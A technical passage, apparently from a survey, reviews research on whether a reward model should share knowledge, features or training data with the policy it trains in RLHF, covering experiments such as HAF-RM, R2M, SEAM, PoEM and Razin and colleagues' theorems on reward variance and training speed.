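The self-rewarding loop does not guarantee correct labels, so the argument for matching depends on what the reward model and the policy have in common. They could share knowledge, internal features, or exposure to the same kinds of answers. Each would help in a different way, and each can be present without the others.

| What the two models share | How it would help | What it predicts |
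|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The reward model can tell when the policy is inventing facts | Matched pairs do better mainly on factual questions near the limit of what the policy knows |
| Features | The reward depends on distinctions that the policy already makes | Giving a reward model access to the policy's internal states improves training |
| Distribution | The reward model has met answers like the policy's | Training a reward model on the policy's answers closes the gap, whatever checkpoint it started from |

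The first and third claims can also be true of an external judge. It may know everything the policy knows and more, and a developer can train it on the policy's answers. Only the second claim makes a good reward depend closely on the policy's own network.

### Shared knowledge

Touvron and colleagues at Meta started the reward models in their 2023 Llama 2 paper from chat model checkpoints, so that the reward and chat models would have the same knowledge. They warned that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in fact. The paper gives this as a reason for the design but reports no comparison with a reward model that started elsewhere.

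Reward models seem to inherit knowledge from their starting checkpoint. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, varying the base model, data and settings. On the same combined preference data, their best reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 in mathematics, compared with 57.9 for the best one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT and 69.9 for one built on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Qwen's instruction-tuned models are themselves strong at mathematics. But this is a reason to start from the most knowledgeable checkpoint, which may not be the one the policy uses.

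A mismatch can mean that the judge has less knowledge than the policy, or more. If the judge has less, it may be unable to check an answer such as the founding date of an obscure town. It then scores the answer on its tone, and a true date earns the same reward as an invented one. A judge with at least as much knowledge as the policy would avoid this.

If the judge knows more than the policy, the worry is that it rewards lucky guesses and so teaches the policy to guess. Whether it does depends on how the judge marks wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one $-c$, and "I don't know" 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of

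$$p - c(1-p), \qquad \text{which is positive when} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With an error penalty of $c = 1$, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the policy is right more than 50% of the time. With $c = 3$, the threshold is 75%. A policy that is right 30% of the time would learn to abstain in both cases. With $c = 0$, any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. So training with a well-informed judge encourages guessing only if the penalty for errors is too small.

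A self-judge, by contrast, may be unable to tell the right date from a wrong one. It then gives both the same mark, and training favours guessing whenever that mark is higher than the mark for abstaining. To discourage invented dates, the judge would have to recognise that it has no support for the date and mark the answer down. Shared knowledge makes this possible, but the judge still has to be prompted or trained to do it. Yuan and colleagues' five-point prompt has no point for admitting uncertainty. Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognise some facts that they can't recall, so on some questions a self-judge is better informed than the same model's answers suggest.

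### Shared features

The claim about features is easiest to state with the notation of Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*. They split each model into a large common part $\phi$, which turns a prompt and answer into internal vectors, and a small output layer:

$$r(x,y) = F\big(\phi(x,y)\big), \qquad \pi(y \mid x) = K\big(\phi(x,y)\big)$$

The reward layer $F$ turns the vectors into a score, and the policy layer $K$ turns them into token probabilities. A standard reward model built from the policy's checkpoint has $F$ in place of $K$, and its copy of $\phi$ drifts away from the policy's during training. HAF-RM keeps both layers on one $\phi$ and trains them together on preference pairs:

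$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) \;-\; \alpha \log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and the second is the DPO loss, in which $s_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance. Liu and colleagues compared the resulting scorer with one trained on the first term alone and with the implicit reward of a model trained on the second alone. The figures are average accuracies on held-out pairs from five preference datasets:

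| Starting model | Reward loss only | DPO loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 69.5% | 68.6% | 74.1% |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained only | 67.1% | 69.8% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 73.2% | 75.9% | 76.5% |

The joint scorer still beat the reward-only scorer when both were trained on one dataset and tested on others about the same subject, but by a smaller margin of 0.9 to 2.3 points on average.

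Learning to answer well therefore helps a network score well. This fits the idea that the two tasks use common features, but it doesn't show that a reward model should share features with the particular policy it trains. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy loss acts as a regulariser that keeps the internal representation from degrading. That would help an external reward model just as much. They also didn't use these scorers to train a policy by reinforcement learning.

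In one check, Liu and colleagues compared text from the joint model's policy layer with text from a separately trained DPO model. When a model standing in for an ideal reward rated the texts as similar in quality, the joint model's scoring layer tended to rate the joint model's text higher. They took this as a sign that the two layers have similar preferences, but a bias towards familiar text would produce the same pattern.

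Sharing $\phi$ guarantees only that the reward can't depend on a distinction that $\phi$ misses, because every possible $F$ gives the same score to two answers with the same vector. $F$ can weigh the distinctions that $\phi$ does make in any way. In the question about the coat, suppose that $\phi$ records two features, clarity and sound arithmetic. The clear but wrong answer A has the values (3, 1) and the correct answer B has (2, 3). A reward layer with weights (2, 0.5) gives A 6.5 and B 5.5. One with weights (0.5, 2) gives A 3.5 and B 7. The two layers give the pair opposite labels from the same features, which is how two reward signals inside one model can disagree on half of all pairs.

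The most direct attempt to use the policy's features is the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, called R2M. It builds on the observation that a policy's internal states already reflect preferences: in the deeper layers, the states for two answers with the same preference label are more alike than those for answers with different labels. R2M works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and R2M saves its last-layer states for each one.
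2. The reward model reads the answer's text and forms a summary vector $H$.
3. An added attention layer uses $H$ to pick out relevant parts of the policy's states and combines them into a second vector $\hat H$.
4. The scoring layer reads the mixture $\omega H + (1-\omega)\hat H$. The weight $\omega$ starts at 1 and falls during training, so the policy's states gradually count for more.
5. After each policy update, the attention and scoring layers train on pairs made of the answers that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest.

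The experiments used a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 and trained policies with RLOO, a method that compares each answer's score with the average of the other answers in its group. With Llama 3 8B Instruct as the policy, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.9% |
| Frozen Skywork model | 28.4% |
| Skywork model with only its scoring layer updated | 31.0% |
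| R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M with random noise in place of the policy's states | 25.4% |
| R2M with untrained added layers | 24.4% |

The result with noise indicates that the policy's states carried useful information and that extra parameters alone didn't produce the gain. But access to the states wasn't enough, since without training, the new layers did no better than noise. Training with R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 78.6% on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The accuracy view and the matching view therefore both predict the improvement, so the experiment can't separate them.

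A direct test would measure how similar the two models' representations are. One common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Feed the same $n$ texts to two models and stack their internal vectors as the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the texts lie in the same arrangement in both models. Rotating one model's vectors leaves the value unchanged, so the models' individual neurons need not correspond.

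*PRISM* (2026) used CKA to compare checkpoints along a training pipeline. A training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning changed the representations considerably, while reinforcement learning left them nearly identical. If preference training behaves the same way, a reward model that starts from the policy's checkpoint won't lose its representational match merely because the policy changes, though its own training on preference pairs could still reduce the match. *PRISM* didn't compare policies with reward models, and a brief search found no study that did, so the claim that matching representations improve training still lacks a direct measurement of the match.

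### Misjudged answers from a common base

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, measured a different kind of mismatch, namely how badly a reward model misjudges the answers its policy is likely to write. They built ten policies and ten reward models of varying quality from Llama 2 7B, using questions from Stack Exchange, and ran RLHF on every combination. Results improved with better reward models and better starting policies, but eventually levelled off.

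To find out why, they had two of the policies answer 1,000 instructions and asked people to choose between the answers. Their best reward model disagreed with the people on about 40% of pairs, although it could reliably tell good reference answers from worse ones. Larger models didn't help, as agreement was 60.5% with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 60.7% with the 13-billion version and 60.4% with the 70-billion version. The pairs may have been hard to judge, since both answers came from reasonably good policies, but choosing at random would give 50% agreement. Sharing a base model with the policy evidently didn't make the reward model a good judge of the policy's answers.

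The measure that Lu and colleagues propose, SEAM, starts from a set $\mathcal X$ of bad answers to an instruction $I$. Each counts according to how likely the policy is to write it and how much the reward model overrates it:

$$\mathrm{SEAM}(I) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal X} \pi(y \mid I)\,\epsilon(y), \qquad \epsilon(y) = \max\big\{r(I,y) - r(I,y_{\mathrm{good}}),\, 0\big\}$$

Here $y_{\mathrm{good}}$ is a reference answer known to be better. If the policy writes a bad answer 20% of the time and the reward model overrates it by 0.5, that answer contributes $0.20 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. A bad answer that the policy writes 1% of the time and the reward model overrates by 3 contributes 0.03, so small errors on common answers can outweigh large errors on rare ones.

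The three versions differ in where the bad answers come from. One takes good answers to 30 similar but different questions, another asks GPT-4 for 30 inferior answers, and the third uses an automated attack to alter answers until the reward model scores them too highly.

The probability of a whole answer depends heavily on its length, so in practice Lu and colleagues replace it with the average log-probability per token. This makes SEAM negative, and they treat the lowest scores as the worst. As written, the change reverses part of the definition. For example, if two bad answers are each overrated by one point and have log-probabilities per token of −2 and −9, they contribute −2 and −9 to the score, so the answer that the policy would almost never write counts as the greater mismatch. Larger reward model errors still make the score worse, as intended, and the practical measure is best understood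 as a detector of those errors.

Removing the 20% of instructions with the lowest scores still improved the results of RLHF by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. GPT-4's bad answers worked best and the automated attacks worst, probably because the attacks produced unnatural text that the policy would rarely write. In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues kept the low-scoring instructions and used them to create extra training examples for both models. This gave a 4% improvement over standard augmentation.

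Both results show that a reward model's errors on particular instructions can hold back training. They are evidence about accuracy as much as matching, because discarding the instructions that the reward model misjudges makes the remaining labels more accurate. Every reward model in the experiment was also trained from the same base model as its policy, so the results can't show what effect a reward model with a different base would have had.

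Familiarity with the policy's answers can also bias a reward model. Malik and colleagues had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models built on each family ranked that family's answers somewhat higher than the other reward models did. Those trained on the Tulu preference data, which includes answers from Tulu 3 SFT, favored Tulu's answers more strongly.

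Such a bonus often cancels in DPO and GRPO, because the answers being compared usually come from the same policy. The bonus changes the update only if some of the answers are more typical of the family than others, in which case it favours the more typical ones.

### Seventeen reward models and one policy

The strongest evidence for matching is a PPO experiment in which Malik and colleagues compared 17 reward models. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B Base. It averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before PPO. Tulu 3 8B DPO, a version of the same policy trained directly on preference pairs, averaged 60.3. The table gives the range of scores within each group of reward models. "Best of 16" is the average score when the reward model only picks among 16 answers from the policy before PPO, and it uses a somewhat different set of benchmarks.

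| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Tulu 3 8B checkpoints, trained on data that included the Tulu preferences | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but poor scorers, including some trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
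| From Tulu 3 8B SFT, trained on Skywork preferences only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

In the first group, the reward model's accuracy made almost no difference. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies that scored about 60, and the best policy came from a reward model scoring only 55.5. But a shared lineage couldn't make up for very poor accuracy. The worst reward model in the second group lowered the policy's score to 38.0.

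The reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the most accurate on the benchmark and the best at choosing among the policy's own answers, yet they barely improved the policy. Reward models based on Tulu 3 8B SFT improved it more, even with the same training recipe. When trained on both preference datasets, with one pass through the data and the same learning rate, a Tulu-based reward model brought the policy to 60.4, while two Llama-based ones brought it to 54.5 and 55.8. With the Tulu preferences alone, the scores were 59.5 and 60.3 for two Tulu-based reward models and 56.4 for the Llama-based one. Runs with the same listed settings differ by about one point, so gaps of three to six points are unlikely to be noise.

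This does not fit well with a simple version of the accuracy view. On the policy's starting answers, the Llama-based reward models were stronger in the sense used here, or at least better at finding the best answer, so on that view they should have trained the policy better.

Shared knowledge is an unlikely explanation. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT were both trained from Llama 3.1 8B Base, so the mismatched reward models had the same pretraining as the policy. They differed from it only in post-training, and they were better at picking correct answers.

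Whether the reward model had trained on similar prompts and answers explains part of the pattern. The reward models trained only on Skywork preferences started from the policy's own checkpoint and still fell two or three points short. They had not trained on the prompts that PPO used, or on the Tulu 3 SFT answers in the Tulu data. But the Llama-based reward model that reached 56.4 had trained on both, so unfamiliar prompts and answers can't explain its shortfall.

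That leaves features specific to the fine-tuned checkpoint and explanations that have little to do with matching. One such explanation is that the Llama-based reward models may have become less accurate as PPO changed the policy's answers. Best-of-16 selection tests a reward model only on answers from the policy before PPO, and Malik and colleagues didn't report accuracy on later answers. Another is that the reward models spread their scores differently over the policy's answers, which can affect how fast the policy learns even when the rankings are equally good.

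The scale of the scores matters too. Multiplying every score by $k$ has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the KL penalty $\beta$ by $k$. Malik and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, then checked the mismatched reward models again with $\beta = 0.0325$, which is equivalent to raising all scores by about 54%, and the gap remained. This makes it less likely that the scores were too small for the penalty, but if a reward model's scores were too large, it would have needed a higher $\beta$.

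The experiment covers one policy and only three reward models from another checkpoint. All 17 reward models used the policy's tokenizer, because PPO is harder to implement when the tokenizers differ, so the comparison includes no reward model from outside the Llama family. None of the 17 runs used self-judging. The matched reward models started from the policy's lineage but learned their preferences from tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, many of them labelled by GPT-4o. The result therefore supports starting a trained scorer from the policy's checkpoint, but not letting the policy label its own answers. A brief search found no replication.

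### The same preferences on different base models

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) reports a comparison suggesting that a reward model's base model does not strongly shape its scores. If it did, reward models built on different bases should disagree even after training on the same preferences. The paper mainly aims to combine policies already trained on other rewards to predict what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce. In one test, the new reward was Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, built on Llama 3.1.

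They tried to reproduce its scores with two sets of reward models. The first contained five smaller Skywork models, three built on Qwen3 and two on Llama 3.2, all trained on the same preference data as the target. The second contained nine reward models from other groups. For each set, they fitted a weighted sum of the scores and measured the share of the target's variation that it explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\tilde r_{\mathrm{target}} - \tilde r_{\mathrm{fit}})^2}{\sum \tilde r_{\mathrm{target}}^2}$$

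The tilde means that the prompt's average score is subtracted from each score, so only differences between answers to the same prompt count. Together, the five Skywork models explained 87% of the variation, and the nine others explained 55%. The best single model in each set explained 84% and 43%, respectively.

These $R^2$ values can be converted into how often two reward models would give a pair of answers the same preference label. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho = \sqrt{R^2}$, the two models order a random pair in the same way with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arcsin\rho$. They would agree on about 87% of pairs for an $R^2$ of 84%, and about 73% for an $R^2$ of 43%. Real scores won't follow the normal distribution exactly, but by this estimate a developer who switched to the best of the nine outside models would change roughly twice as many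 labels as one who switched to the best small Skywork model.

The comparison suggests that preference data matter a lot, but it doesn't separate data from lineage. The first set of reward models shared the target's data, but it also included two Llama models. Hamidieh and colleagues combined the policies trained with the five small reward models to imitate the policy trained with the target, and most of the weight went to the policy trained with the Llama 3.2 3B reward model. The first set was also more accurate, scoring 61 to 76 on RewardBench 2, against 26 to 58 for the four outside models with published scores, and accurate reward models tend to agree with one another whatever their origin. A cleaner comparison would also include reward models that share the target's base but not its data.

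In part of *PoEM*, language policies that all started from the same small Qwen3 model moved in similar directions when trained with different reward models. Hamidieh and colleagues took ten varied reward models and tried to predict each one from the other nine. The other rewards explained a median of 50% of the variation in the held-out reward, while changes in the other policies' answer probabilities explained 88% of the changes in the held-out policy. The starting policy seems to limit how any reward model can change it in a short training run, so two reward models can differ more in their scores than in their effects on the policy.

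Other evidence shows that a reward model retains biases from its base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Google's Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. The underlying language models showed the same difference in their answer probabilities before any reward training.

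Preference data narrowed the gap but often didn't close it. In a run on 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap shrank over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Closing it took around 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Another group's reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the base model, still showed a marked gap after more than 630,000.

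The two findings concern different kinds of question. Hamidieh and colleagues scored full answers to ordinary and harmful requests, which preference datasets cover extensively. Christian and colleagues chose value-laden questions with one-word answers, which such datasets rarely cover. Plausibly, the preference data largely determine the reward where they include many relevant examples, and the base model has more influence where they don't. On questions the data rarely cover, a reward model from the policy's own lineage would then tend to share the policy's existing leanings, so it would match the policy well but do little to change it.

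A reward model can improve a policy from a different lineage. In the R2M experiments, the frozen Llama-based Skywork model raised the win rate of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct from 15.5% to 21.9%, a slightly larger gain than it gave the Llama policy. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that its 7-billion-parameter reward model, POLAR-7B, improved a Llama 3.1 policy by an average of 9.0% over 20 benchmarks. That policy was 6.7% better than one trained with WorldPM, a reward model ten times as large. Unlike ordinary reward models, POLAR has the advantage of comparing each answer with a reference answer. Neither study tested a reward model started from the policy's own checkpoint, which might have done better.

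These successes show that the reward model doesn't always have to share the policy's lineage, but they don't explain the drop that Malik and colleagues found when they changed only the starting checkpoint and kept the preference data the same. Two reward models trained on the same data may agree on most ordinary pairs and still train a policy differently, because PPO shifts probability towards whichever answers score highest. If they disagree mostly about those answers, high average agreement on samples from the starting policy gives little warning of the disagreement.

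## Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks two answers. PPO and similar methods also use the difference between the scores, so two reward models with identical rankings can change a policy at very different speeds. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens. The result could explain why the most accurate reward models in the PPO experiment barely improved the policy, although Malik and colleagues didn't report the spread of those models' scores.

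### Order and distance

For Razin and colleagues, the accuracy $\mathrm{acc}(r)$ of a reward model $r$ is the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the order of their true quality. This accuracy is on-policy if the policy itself wrote the answers and off-policy if they came from elsewhere. Only on-policy accuracy makes a judge "stronger" in the sense used here. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores of the policy's answers are:

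$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))^2\big] = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. Answers that the policy rarely writes hardly count, however extreme their scores.

If every sampled answer earns the same reward, the policy gradient carries no information about which answer was better. According to *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), this is why some training methods filter out prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves.

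Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, and compare two rewards:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Ordered reward | Flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

The ordered reward ranks all three pairs correctly, but its variance is only about 0.0025 because it gives nearly the same score to the two answers the policy usually writes. The flawed reward wrongly ranks B above C, and its variance is about 0.247, roughly 100 times as large. Its accuracy is 67% if all three pairs count equally, but 98% on pairs of different answers sampled from the policy, because C seldom appears.

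If each answer has its own adjustable logit (the number that softmax turns into a probability), gradient ascent changes that logit at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$. The rates for A, B and C are about −0.005, 0.00005 and 0.005 under the ordered reward, and about −0.25, 0.25 and 0.00005 under the flawed reward. The flawed reward therefore moves the policy about 50 times as fast at first. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, it raises the average true quality from 0.255 to 0.455 in about a twentieth of the time the ordered reward takes.

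### The three theorems

Razin and colleagues treat training as a continuous process with exact gradients. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$. The first theorem covers any language model that produces its tokens through softmax:

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{C}{L^2 J^2}\, \Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $L$ is the maximum answer length, $J$ bounds how strongly the weights affect the logits during training, and $C$ depends on $\gamma$ and the KL penalty. An eightfold drop in variance doubles the bound. The bound applies to both the training reward and true quality. The proof uses the fact that low variance makes the gradient small. A small gradient could still grow quickly, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small.

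In the three-answer example, the variances differ by a factor of about 100, so the lower bounds on training time differ by a factor of about 4.7. The example's policy is tabular, meaning each answer has its own logit. Razin and colleagues prove a tighter bound for such policies, with an exponent of −1/2, which gives a factor of about 10. Neither factor predicts the ratio of training times, because a lower bound only rules out faster training. The general bound is also tiny, since $L^2$ exceeds 260,000 for answers of up to 512 tokens, so it is more useful for showing how speed depends on variance than for estimating training time.

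The other two theorems apply only to tabular policies. In the second, $y^+$ is an answer whose quality exceeds the policy's starting average by more than $\gamma$, and $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible answers. For any starting policy and any time $T$, however long, there are two reward models $r$ and $r'$ such that

$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ t_\gamma = \Omega(T), \qquad \text{while} \qquad \mathrm{acc}(r') \le \frac{2}{|\mathcal Y|} \ \text{ and } \ t_\gamma = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)}\right)$$

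where $t_\gamma$ now refers to true quality. The accurate reward model gives all answers nearly the same score, in the right order. The inaccurate one gives $y^+$ a high score and puts almost everything else in the wrong order. A more general version allows nearly any pair of accuracies, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models tend to be slow. "Fast" is also relative, because a policy that almost never writes $y^+$ still needs a long time to learn it.

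The third theorem shows that how quickly a reward model improves a policy can depend on which good answers the policy already produces. The setup has two good answers and two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a different one of those answers and the same low score to everything else. Some starting policies produce the first answer fairly often and the second almost never, and others do the reverse. Each reward model quickly improves the policies that already produce the answer it scores highly, but can take arbitrarily long to improve the others, even though all the policies start with the same average quality.

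This theorem makes rigorous one part of the matching view, that the best reward model depends on the policy. However, the match is between the reward model's scores and the answers the policy is likely to give. The theorem doesn't require the two models to share weights, knowledge or features.

### Six reward models for one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, to serve as the policy, and used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the standard of true quality. They trained five reward models, each starting from the policy, on pairs of answers that ArmoRM had ranked. The policy wrote the answers for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the training prompts, and the rest of the answers came from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's own scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserved the rankings and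 reduced the variance.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The variances are comparable because Razin and colleagues rescaled each reward to have a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts. A variance of 0.630 therefore means that about 63% of the total variance in scores was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, and the policy can't learn from it.

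Training the reward model on the policy's own answers doubled the reward variance and raised on-policy accuracy by seven points, but it lowered off-policy accuracy by 13 points. A benchmark of other models' answers would have ranked the five trained reward models almost in reverse.

Razin and colleagues then trained the policy with each reward, using RLOO. ArmoRM with shrunken scores raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. More surprisingly, for the first couple of epochs (about one full pass through the training prompts in this set-up), the policy gained more from one of the trained reward models than from ArmoRM itself, even though ArmoRM was the measure of success. The correlations below relate each property of the reward models to the gains after one epoch:

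| Property | Gain in the training reward (Pearson) | Gain in true quality (Pearson) | Gain in true quality (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.76 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.93 | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Variance almost perfectly predicted how fast the policy raised the reward it was training on. A combination of variance and accuracy best predicted true quality, as one would expect if variance determines the speed of training and accuracy determines its direction.

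These correlations come from only six reward models, and the one with shrunken scores strongly influences them. That model is also artificial, closer to one that gives no signal on half of the prompts than to one that scores cautiously. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained reward models in exactly the same order, so we can't tell from those five which of the two mattered.

The rank correlations are consistent with only one order of gains in true quality. The reward model with 50% on-policy prompts produced the largest gain, followed by those with 75%, 100% and 25%, then ArmoRM with shrunken scores, and finally the reward model with no on-policy prompts. A mixture of answers did slightly better than the policy's answers alone, perhaps because the policy's answers soon change during training.

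Variance correlated less strongly with true quality in four repeats with a smaller Pythia policy, at between 0.26 and 0.41. The combined measure still reached 0.73 or more in three of the repeats. It reached only 0.29 in the fourth, where the five trained reward models had similar variances, leaving little difference to compare.

### Four public reward models

A second experiment used public reward models with several policies. The first row of the table gives each reward model's score on RewardBench, and the other rows give the gain in true quality, again according to ArmoRM. The "SFT" policies are pretrained models that Razin and colleagues fine-tuned on UltraFeedback.

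| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia 1B SFT | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B SFT | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 3B SFT | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
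| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model varied with the policy, as the third theorem allows, but only modestly. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the highest benchmark score, was best for four of the six policies, and some of the leads were smaller than the differences between repeated runs. When Razin and colleagues used GRPO instead of RLOO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its clear lead on Llama 3.2 1B SFT, and all four reward models gave about the same result.

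Lineage doesn't explain the pattern well. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did best with three of the four Llama policies, but also with Pythia 2.8B, which comes from an unrelated family.

RM-Gemma-2B shows that high reward variance does not guarantee a large gain in true quality. It had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was the least accurate on the policies' answers. Training Llama 3.2 1B SFT with RM-Gemma-2B raised the policy's score from that reward model by 0.898, but raised true quality by only 0.274. Training with GRM-Gemma-2-2B raised true quality slightly more, although the policy's score from that reward model rose by only 0.487.

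### Fitting a reward model to the policy's answers

The five trained reward models differed in how much on-policy data they had seen, and those that had seen the most had the highest variance. They all started from the same checkpoint, so lineage can't explain the differences between them. ArmoRM, an external standard, supplied all the labels. The experiment therefore supports training a reward model on the policy's answers, but it doesn't test whether the policy should judge its own answers.

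A developer can do the same with an external judge by collecting the policy's answers, labeling them against a trusted standard, and fine-tuning the judge on the labeled answers. Self-judging also doesn't guarantee high variance. In two of the self-judging experiments described earlier, the scores clustered so closely that they separated the policy's answers poorly.

Raising the variance artificially doesn't solve the problem either. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, but with a limited number of samples it also amplifies the noise in the gradient. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that scaling the scores didn't change the trends.

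### When only the ranking counts

The theorems describe plain policy gradients, but some common methods discard the distances between scores. GRPO normalises scores within each group, so a group of one answer A and one answer B gets the same advantages from the ordered reward as from the flawed one. Shrinking all the scores on a prompt has almost no effect under GRPO, though rescaling a tiny difference also magnifies any error in it. Razin and colleagues tried GRPO with the public reward models but not with the shrunken ArmoRM scores.

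DPO uses only the label of which response won, so reward variance has no direct role in it. Most of the self-judging loops described earlier use DPO, so the theorems have little bearing on their speed.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a judge's accuracy was often an unreliable guide to how well it trained a policy under DPO. They trained Qwen3 judges to compare short stories. Some reasoned before choosing, and others chose immediately. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy reached a higher peak with the judge that chose immediately. In a separate test with one reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

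All these accuracies are off-policy, because Raychev and colleagues measured them on stories written by people. The judges that trained better policies may have been more accurate on the policy's stories, but the experiment couldn't establish this. The gold judge may also have favoured policies trained by the immediate judges, since it too chose immediately. When a different Qwen model compared the best stories from two of the settings, the policies trained by the immediate judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

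Using a larger judge still helped, even beyond the policy's size. With immediate judges and a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the judge from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters raised the policy's rating from 1,467 to 1,630. So the experiment is evidence against choosing a judge by its benchmark accuracy, but not against using a more capable external judge.

### Getting stuck on mediocre answers

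Reward variance at the start of training doesn't fully determine how fast a policy will learn, because the variance changes as the policy does. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a completely correct reward can lead a policy into a long stall. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time and a bad one 49% of the time, with correct rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.08. Each answer's logit changes at a rate of $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$, which is 0.44 for the mediocre answer and only 0.011 for the excellent one. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer nearly all the time, so the reward variance falls close to zero and learning almost stops.

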